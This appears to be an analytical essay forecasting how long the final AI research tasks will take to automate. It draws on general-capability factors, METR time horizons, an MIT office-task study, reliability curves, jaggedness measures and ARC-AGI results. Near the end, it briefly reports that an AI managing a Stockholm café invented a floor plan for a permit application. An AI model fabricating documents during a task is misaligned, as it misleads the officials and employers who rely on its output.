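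### Why correlated scores don't imply close thresholds

According to the general-factor argument for sudden automation, one number accounts for most of a model's results on very different tests, and raising it improves the model at everything. The remaining tasks should therefore become automatable at about the same time.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation shows whether scores move together, while the length of the remainder depends on how far apart the task thresholds are. In the invented table, the best model gets 80% on coding and only 10% on choosing experiments. On a straight line through the scores, even a model with 100% on coding would get only about 12% on choosing experiments. If we add 50 points to every score for choosing experiments, the correlations, the weights in G and the 87% all stay the same, because standardising removes each test's average. The strength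 of a general factor therefore doesn't show whether AI is close to being able to choose experiments or far from it.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark its own difficulty, D. At the recent pace, two benchmarks 0.1 units apart in difficulty would fall about two months apart, and two that are 3 units apart would fall more than five years apart. The formula could fit perfectly in either case, so a good fit alone doesn't show how close together benchmarks will fall.

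Tadepalli's model estimates how much research is left to humans, and its estimates can be put on the same capability scale. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability, so one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. At Tadepalli's central tail index of 1.31, cutting the human share of research from 10% to 1% takes 0.48 units, a little under half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At the bottom of his range, 0.52, it takes 1.2 units, slightly more than the whole distance. The required gain differs between the two cases even though a single factor drives progress in both.

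The last research tasks could also be automated quickly if AI abilities reflect several factors rather than one. Even if research judgement were a separate ability from coding, AI could acquire both soon if both improved fast. Something like this may have happened in 2024. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven models from the following six months. He attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise. Yet Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in frontier capabilities roughly doubled from spring 2024, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. With only seven models in each group, the fall in the first component's share could well be chance, but these results show no sign that weaker correlations go with slower progress.

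*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on a scale like the ECI come from modelling assumptions, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. Two thresholds can therefore look close on one reasonable scale and far apart on another. Converting the gap into calendar time avoids this problem for tasks AI has already learned, but for future tasks the conversion requires the past trend to continue.

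The variance that the general factor doesn't explain also matters more for the last tasks than for typical ones. A factor that explains 80% of the variance on a test still leaves errors with a standard deviation 45% as large as that of the scores. Across sixty tests, if those errors were independent and normally distributed, a model's worst result would typically fall short of what its general score predicts by about one standard deviation of the scores. The last tasks to be automated are by definition the ones where AI does worst, so relying on a one-factor model's average accuracy makes the final stretch of automation look shorter than it would be.

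### Why the scores rise together

Krakauer says a general factor can mean either a statistical summary of the correlations or a real cause of them. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them.

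The difference matters most for tasks that are hard to score, such as picking a research direction. In a deep world, AI gets better at these tasks even without being trained on them, while in a contingent world someone has to build training data for each one, which is hardest when good results are hard to recognise.

Benchmark scores would correlate strongly across older and newer models whether or not AI abilities share one general factor, because abilities that improve steadily over time correlate with each other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates therefore tend to correlate more strongly.

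Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on individual benchmarks. With the time trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, still far above what shuffled data would give. So models that are above the line on one benchmark tend to be above it on others. But this method doesn't remove the effects of model size or budget. A laboratory that spends more than its rivals can raise all its scores at once by training a larger model or paying for more kinds of training data.

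A test that every model fails can't contribute to a general factor, because it shows no differences between models to correlate. Ilić started with 60 tests and dropped more than half of them because too many models did no better than guessing. This was sensible for his purpose, but his 85% therefore applies only to tests that models could already partly do. As a result, the evidence for a general factor is weakest for the tasks that would be automated last. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks with a clear answer, and Ho and colleagues think their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

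Laboratories' training choices could also produce the correlations, because developers know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It thinks the heavy investment in specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Neither is decisive. A laboratory might buy such data even if training on one field helped a lot with others.

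Contingent progress could also be fast. Epoch AI expects that laboratories can keep raising all the scores if they have enough suitable data and computing power. If so, the last research tasks could be automated together because laboratories worked on all of them at once. The timing would depend on how much effort each task got, which can't be inferred from the general factor.

### Predicting tests made after the models

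Developers can't train a model for a test that doesn't exist yet, so a general factor that predicts how older models do on newer tests is harder to explain as the result of training for particular benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks released after GPT-4. They based the prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, using a relationship fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The prediction was accurate, and programming ability influenced it most. A common set of abilities therefore predicted performance both on a new kind of task and for a much stronger model.

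METR's time horizons, published in 2025 for models going back to 2019, are a second example. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between general capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

These results weaken the objection that the general factor comes only from training for the tests. But the release-date problem remains. METR's results cover six years of rapid progress, and over that range any measure that rises with time would predict the horizon fairly well. Ho and colleagues also chose their 60% at random, so the line was usually fitted to models both older and newer than the ones it predicted, which is easier than predicting the next generation of models.

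The new tests were also only partly new. Agent tasks and METR's software tasks both have results that a program can score, and both draw on coding, which laboratories were already training. Predictions are also less reliable for unusual models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* introduces a tool that fills in a model's missing scores from its known ones, but it can't do this reliably when the model's strengths and weaknesses are unlike any other model's in the table.

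Epoch AI proposes testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models haven't trained on it, and checking whether scores correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention than tests they pass easily, which would make abilities look less connected than they are. For AI research, a suitable benchmark might ask models to choose between experiments whose results are known but unpublished. A strong correlation with general capability would be evidence for the deep world. Estimating how far models are from the threshold would still require the scores themselves.

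## Whether success rates climb on all tasks at once, and how long high reliability takes

A general factor doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Researchers measure that by plotting a model's success rate against the time each task takes a person. If the curve is steep, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding on tasks of one length, then does the same on somewhat longer ones. If the curve is nearly flat, AI improves on short and long tasks together but takes a long time to become reliable at any of them.

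### What the slope means

METR fits this curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the slope. The table shows how success rates change when the horizon grows from 4 to 16 hours. The middle column has a slope typical of METR's results, and the right-hand column has one close to that found in a large study of office work.

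| Task length | Very steep (b = 3) | METR's tasks (b = 0.77) | Office tasks (b = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% → 100% | 74% → 89% | 54% → 58% |
| 4 hours | 50% → 98% | 50% → 74% | 50% → 54% |
| 16 hours | 2% → 50% | 26% → 50% | 46% → 50% |

With the very steep curve, AI's success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 50% to nearly 100%. Models that give each task a threshold, as Tadepalli's does, assume a curve like this. With the flattest curve, AI's success rate rises by about four percentage points at every task length, but AI does not fully automate tasks of any length. No task then has an obvious threshold, and when AI can take over a task depends on how reliable the work has to be.

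### Office tasks improve together

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the study of office work, from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers started with the US government's list of occupational tasks and kept those where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 wrote a realistic example of each task, and 41 models from June 2023 to August 2025 supplied answers. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers each, without knowing that AI had written them. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

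Mertens and colleagues found that AI models succeeded 60% of the time, and that success fell by only six to seven percentage points for tasks ten times longer. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The researchers call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave that hits one group of tasks at a time. When they fitted METR's data in the same way, success fell four times as steeply, from 60% to 34% for tasks ten times longer.

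They published a first version in March 2026 and a much larger one in July.

| | March version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Worker evaluations | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Fall in success for tasks ten times longer | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Best models, spring 2024 to summer 2025 | About 50% to 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours | About 60% to over 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
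| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Projected success on most text tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The projections apply only to minimally sufficient quality and assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, so Mertens and colleagues regard them as an upper bound. They expect near-perfect success to take several more years, which matters most for work where few errors are acceptable.

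The July estimates for the best models show how slowly the last few percentage points of reliability could come. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise by about 51% a year. For a task of the median length, 2 hours 45 minutes, this means 80% success around the end of 2026, 90% around the end of 2028, 95% in late 2030 and 99% in 2034. A task ten times longer reaches each level only about nine months later, so in these data high reliability adds far more delay than task length does. The later dates depend heavily on the assumed S-shaped curve, and the researchers warn that other curves could give materially different results.

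The study's design may also have flattened the slope. The researchers capped answers at 700 words to limit the raters' workload, although a tenth of the tasks would take a person 25 hours or more. Few jobs that long produce so little text, and a rater can't easily tell from a short answer whether the work behind it was as careful as a person's. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the slope. But Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to match theirs, which they consider implausible.

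The time horizon depends heavily on the quality standard. In the March version, the best models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient work, but only nine minutes for work of at least average quality.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR reads its 80% time horizon off the same fitted curve. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/b), where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon at a slope of 1 and a smaller fraction at flatter slopes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

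| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows no clear sign of closing, but its size is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 minutes to nearly three hours. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task lengths from how well models do, estimates that the best models succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 40 minutes, a ratio of only three. For the MIT tasks the ratio would be about 30,000, because success rates vary so little with task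 length that models barely reach 80% even on very short tasks.

METR's ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon are probably somewhat too large. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR (2026) tested this by counting Claude Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, so the ratio dropped from ten to between four and five. Errors in the recorded task lengths also inflate the ratio.

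Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two. The curves can still give a rough idea of how long each gain in reliability takes on tasks of a fixed length. The METR column below assumes a slope of 0.77 and a horizon that doubles every 131 days.

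| Rise in success rate | METR's tasks | MIT's office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 11 months | 3.4 years |
| 80% to 90% | 7 months | 2.0 years |
| 90% to 99% | 19 months | 5.8 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 19 months | 5.6 years |

So although METR's tasks look much more like a crashing wave than the MIT ones do, AI would still take over two years to go from an 80% to a 99% success rate on them.

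### Whether AI fails the same tasks every time

An 80% success rate could mean that AI always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it succeeds on each task 80% of the time. Retrying helps only in the second case.

A simple explanation of the curves assumes that errors occur at random. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n steps, each with the same small probability ε of a fatal error. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, so a model's horizon at success rate q, the number of steps it can complete at that rate, is about −ln(q)/ε. Halving ε doubles the horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 69 times shorter.

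METR's ratios are larger than 3.1, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with a ratio of four or more could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure, if that risk varies from task to task. It could equally come from tasks on which the risk rises as the work goes on. We can't tell these cases apart from the curve alone, but repeated runs of the same task give some evidence.

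METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the factor would be nearly nine, given how quickly success rates typically fall with task length in METR's data. AI therefore fails many of the same tasks repeatedly, and rerunning it won't remove most of those failures.

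### Which curve fits AI research

METR's tasks are closer to AI research in subject, but they come with complete instructions, and a program scores the results. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The MIT tasks have human judges, but they give the models all the information they need and don't involve running code or experiments.

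Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in slope. In the March version of the MIT study, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.25 per tenfold increase in task length, slightly flatter than the average of 0.31. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a curve is steeper when longer tasks contain longer chains of steps that all have to be right. Much engineering work in a laboratory is like this. An error in preparing a dataset can ruin every later stage of a training run, whereas a weak paragraph in an office memo leaves the rest usable.

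Even among METR's tasks, difficulty doesn't rise at a constant rate with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed that rate to vary and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. AI could therefore get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks fairly quickly, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours took much more progress.

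Models may have made too little progress at research judgement to fit either curve. When METR updated its suite in November 2026, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result doesn't indicate how soon models will start to succeed.

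Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined figures from OpenAI's internal work and concluded that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. This is one commentator's reading of only four months of data, but the data come from real research. It seems most likely that success rates on checkable engineering follow something like METR's curve, while those on tasks that people have to judge rise more slowly.

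### When people have to redo failed work

Suppose a project would take people 1,000 hours without AI. AI attempts 990 hours' worth of the work and people do the other 10. If 80% of AI's work, measured in hours, is usable, people have to redo the remaining 198 hours' worth and work 208 hours in total. The automated share is then about 79% rather than 99%, and the Amdahl ceiling on the speedup is 4.8x.

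If AI attempts a fraction a of the work and a fraction q of the results stand, then

human share = 1 − aq

| Results that stand (q) | Ceiling if AI attempts 90% | If AI attempts 99% | If AI attempts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

If 80% of the AI's results hold up, extending AI to the last 1% of the work raises the maximum speedup only from 4.8 to 5 times. Improving reliability from 80% to 90% instead would nearly double the maximum speedup.

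This calculation assumes that people spot failures at no cost and then start again from scratch. Let c be the time needed to check a piece of work and e the time needed to repair a failed one, both as fractions of the time a person would need to do it. Then

human share = (1 − a) + a(c + e(1 − q))

If checking takes a tenth of the original time, the ceiling in the example falls from 4.8 to 3.3. If checking takes no time and repairs take half the original time, it rises to 9.2. The MIT ratings suggest that repairs are often quicker than starting again. Workers judged 40% of the answers not good enough to use as they were, but put no more than about a tenth in the lowest three categories, which call for substantial or complete rework. In research, however, a mistake that nobody notices for a month may invalidate the experiments that followed it, and e can then exceed 1.

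Retries could help much more, but only if an automatic test catches every failure and each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others. With an 80% chance per attempt, three attempts would give a 99.2% chance of at least one success, and the ceiling would rise to 56. But the repeated failures in METR's data make independence unrealistic.

### Broad competence with a slow finish

On the MIT curve, AI reaches the same success rate on tasks ten times as long only nine months later, so it could soon be attempting nearly all the work in a laboratory. But at that pace, going from 80% to 99% reliability would take nearly eight years. AI would attempt 99% of the work throughout, while the maximum speedup of the research rose from 4.8 times to 50 times. The amount of work people have to repair would therefore fall gradually, even if AI began attempting nearly all tasks suddenly.

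Even with METR's steeper curves, the final stretch of automation takes longer than in Tadepalli's model. That model counts tasks well within the horizon as automated, but on the fitted curve they still fail at a rate of about (t/h)^b, where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and b is the slope. If people redo the failed tasks, the human share can't keep falling faster than the failure rate. At a slope of 0.77, cutting failures tenfold requires a horizon 20 times as long, compared with 5.8 times in Tadepalli's central case. The human share would then take about a year and a half to fall from 10% to 1%, instead of 11 months.

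The slow finish could end before AI is nearly perfect, because people make mistakes too. METR cites research estimating that people fail at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. The calculation also assumes that only people can catch and repair AI's failures. Once other AI systems can do that as well as people, failed work no longer takes up human time. The human share of the work can then fall to zero even while AI still often fails at the first attempt, unless a laboratory keeps people involved for other reasons.

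## Uneven AI abilities as evidence that some tasks will hold out

AI keeps failing at some tasks that look easy to people. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes an OpenAI model that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and an AI café manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. This unevenness in AI's abilities across tasks, relative to people's, is called *jaggedness*. If it lasts, people may keep doing the research tasks that AI does worst long after AI has taken over the others.

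The term "Jagged Frontier" dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI made the consultants substantially better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they chose the name because the pattern didn't match people's intuitions about which tasks are hard. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other irregularities that researchers have since called jagged, such as larger models doing worse on some benchmarks. This section covers only unevenness across tasks.

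### Measuring jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. The first step is to choose which abilities to compare. A list of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning is short, but high scores on it may not carry over to real work. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret but can run to thousands of entries. A third option is to use the tasks people use AI for, but these change with the economy and lag behind what models can do. For AI research, a list of practical skills seems the best fit, and Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks could serve as one.

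The next choice is which people to compare the model with. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues use the average of a group, which can be ordinary adults or experts. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that group counts as smooth, even if it is better or worse than the group at everything. In a laboratory, the relevant comparison for each task is with the specialist who would otherwise do it, and no single person could meet that standard across all the tasks.

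For each task, the model's score becomes a number of human standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues limit z to between −3 and 3 so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped z-scores. They illustrate the index with two Google models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

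| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (human average 6.24) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (human average 64.2%) | 41% | 75% |
| Visual puzzles z | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and less jagged, because its visual score rose more than its mathematics score. Morris and colleagues offer this as a worked example, and two tests are far too few to support a finding. The human comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics contest attracts strong students. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

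J also doesn't directly measure a model's lowest scores or how fast they rise, and how long the last research tasks take to automate depends on both. A model that is equally bad at everything has a J of zero but can't automate any of the tasks. If a model's z-scores range from 0.5 to 3, it is jagged but still beats the average person in the comparison group at every task.

### The weakest ability that research needs

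AI can't do all of AI research until it is good enough at every task involved. Its weakest ability will reach that point last, even if its average ability keeps rising. This is the basic argument that uneven abilities, or "jaggedness", will make the last tasks hold out.

In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick discusses an objection from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that human ability is more or less fixed while AI ability keeps growing, so AI will eventually beat people even at the things it does relatively badly. Mollick replies that some weaknesses may hardly improve at all. For example, language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as they do them, and one attempt to map AI abilities found rapid progress in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. He thinks AI might become superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people do.

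A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that when AI's average research skill reaches human level, its weakest skill is still two standard deviations short. People then keep the task that depends on that skill for four years if the skill improves by half a standard deviation a year, and for six months if it improves by four. The speed at which the average skill improves doesn't affect these times. If every skill improved by four standard deviations a year, jaggedness (J) would stay the same, but the remainder would last only six months. Persistent jaggedness therefore implies a long remainder only if the weak skills also improve slowly.

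*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. Coey gives no measurements of this gap. He also warns against judging AI by its worst performance, since by the time a very uneven system matches people at its worst task, it will be far better than them at most others.

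Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever skills it lacks. They also suggest that how jagged a system is affects how people lose work. Highly jagged systems would tend to work alongside people, who fill in the weak spots. Smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they became good and cheap enough, and then replace people on a large scale.

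### How finely the work divides

Even if AI skills stay fixed, the amount of work left to people depends on whether they can hand over parts of a job separately. Coey shows this with a simple model in which a job's output is the product of the scores on all its tasks, so a bad score on one task lowers the output of the whole job. If the job is easy to split up, each task goes to whichever of the person or the AI does it better. If it isn't, one of them has to take a whole bundle of tasks, including those they do badly.

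Suppose a job has four tasks, a person scores 0.9 on each, and AI scores 0.99 on three but only 0.3 on the fourth.

| How the job divides | Tasks AI does | Output | AI takes over completely when its weak score passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into four separate tasks | 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Into two pairs | 2 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

When the job divides fully, AI takes over three-quarters of it early, and the person keeps the last task until AI matches them at it. If the job can't be divided, the person keeps all of it for longer, and then AI takes over the whole job at once. This happens before AI's weakest skill reaches human level, because its strengths elsewhere make up for the weakness. The weakest ability therefore sets the date of full automation only where the work divides cleanly.

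In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence, in two days. He estimates the equivalent human work at about 12 years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone with expertise still had to handle them. This work could be separated from the rest, so it hardly limited the gain. Even if an expert spent a full week on every review, the work would go nearly 50 times as fast as before. The obstacles also had more to do with access than with ability, and later AI systems have had access to messaging and email.

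Mollick's other example is making slides. Language models could already choose and summarise the content, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator in late 2025, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and the whole job worked much better. Mollick borrows the term *reverse salient* from Thomas Hughes, a historian of early electricity systems, for the one problem holding back a whole system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, so he expects progress to come in sudden jumps with little warning. He adds that every jump so far has left new gaps that people have to fill.

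In AI research, writing a data filter to a specification is easy to hand over separately, but choosing the next experiment probably isn't, because a researcher relies on details she noticed while running the last one. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs so that tasks are easier to separate, and AI laboratories have more reason to do this than almost anyone. Reorganising would bring automation forward, but the fewer tasks left over would hold out for longer.

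### Why the weak spots may be the tasks that are hard to score

One explanation for jaggedness is how laboratories train models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works for mathematics and code, which a program can check. It works much less well for decisions whose results take months to appear and also depend on many other factors.

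ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, argues that AI can reliably automate a task if the model knows enough about the subject and there is a way to check the results. It considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description, because how well a model reasons depends on what it knows. In its view, AI is strong where somebody has paid to collect the knowledge and build the checks.

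The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, had spent months tuning the training of a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by hand before he left an AI agent to work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that were hard for a person to spot because they affected one another. Karpathy concluded that people should remove themselves from the process wherever there is an objective measure. But he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to areas that are harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

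This is one researcher's experience with a small model, where each trial is quick and gives a clear number. The work is still research and not just coding, so some of what researchers consider intuition can be automated when the results are easy to score. The same skill might take much longer to automate at the scale of a frontier model, where each trial is very expensive and a laboratory can run only a few.

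Wiblin agrees that the amount of feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. But he points out that companies have also worked harder on coding than on anything else, because it has a large market and speeds up their own research. AI's progress in coding therefore doesn't show how far it would get in a less measurable skill with the same effort.

It is also unclear how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. It would help a lot in Epoch AI's deep world, where one underlying ability drives most scores. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain mediocre at overseeing a research programme. Wiblin says laboratories may know the answer from their own experiments but haven't published it.

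Coey gives a reason to doubt that research judgement is special. Evolution favoured people who were good at recognising faces, using language and guessing what others think, and AI has steadily caught up on all of these. Scientific intuition is plausibly another such ability, so he sees no reason for it to be different. He imagines an AI that could repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 but still lose to the best human at selling business software. If he is right, the last ability to reach human level may be one that AI research doesn't need. The analogy is weakened, however, by a difference in training data, since developers had enormous numbers of faces and sentences to use, while records of good and bad research decisions are scarce.

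### Two gaps that closed within months

The ARC-AGI tests are a good check on claims that a weakness will last, because their designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats anything below 5% as noise. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. In February 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported a verified score of 72.9%. Its system combined many candidate answers, so the score does not measure a single model's unaided ability, and the system cost $39 a puzzle, more than twice as much as the human testers. Still, the gap between AI and people had mostly closed in under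 nine months.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.50% for the best model, although people can solve every game. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory.

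Specialists at ARC Prize wrongly predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also noticed an almost binary pattern, in which a model that works out how a game functions usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. That looks like a sharp threshold rather than gradual improvement.

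However, the scoring made the jump look more sudden than it was. Each level's score is the square of the model's efficiency relative to a person's, and the test stops a model that uses five times as many moves as people do. A model that finished every level just within this limit would score only about 4%, so early progress barely showed in the scores.

Part of the gap also came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became long. OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the tests, accepted general settings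 of this kind as fair. Memory is also Mollick's main example of a stubborn weakness. Here, keeping notes and summaries made up for much of that weakness without any change to the model, although it is not the same as learning permanently.

### Whether such gains reach messy work

People who expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate can reply that AI should catch up quickly on these tests, because they are famous, a program scores them, and laboratories compete on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models had in effect trained on the two earlier tests, because a laboratory can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, it cites a Google model that used the test's numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt.

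This explains less of the result on ARC-AGI-3. Its designers made the private games different from the public ones, so memorising the public games wouldn't help much. A laboratory could still train on large numbers of invented games in the same style, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Astra's score is good evidence that a weakness can disappear within months once there is a way to measure it, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can measure performance well.

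Wiblin collected results on messier work in July 2026, before Astra came out. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models' final balances had risen in a year from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work, the best model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

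Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, also put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and sometimes forgot to order food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't show that the AI managed badly. Wiblin makes the more telling point that the shop's AI handled daily operations but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy.

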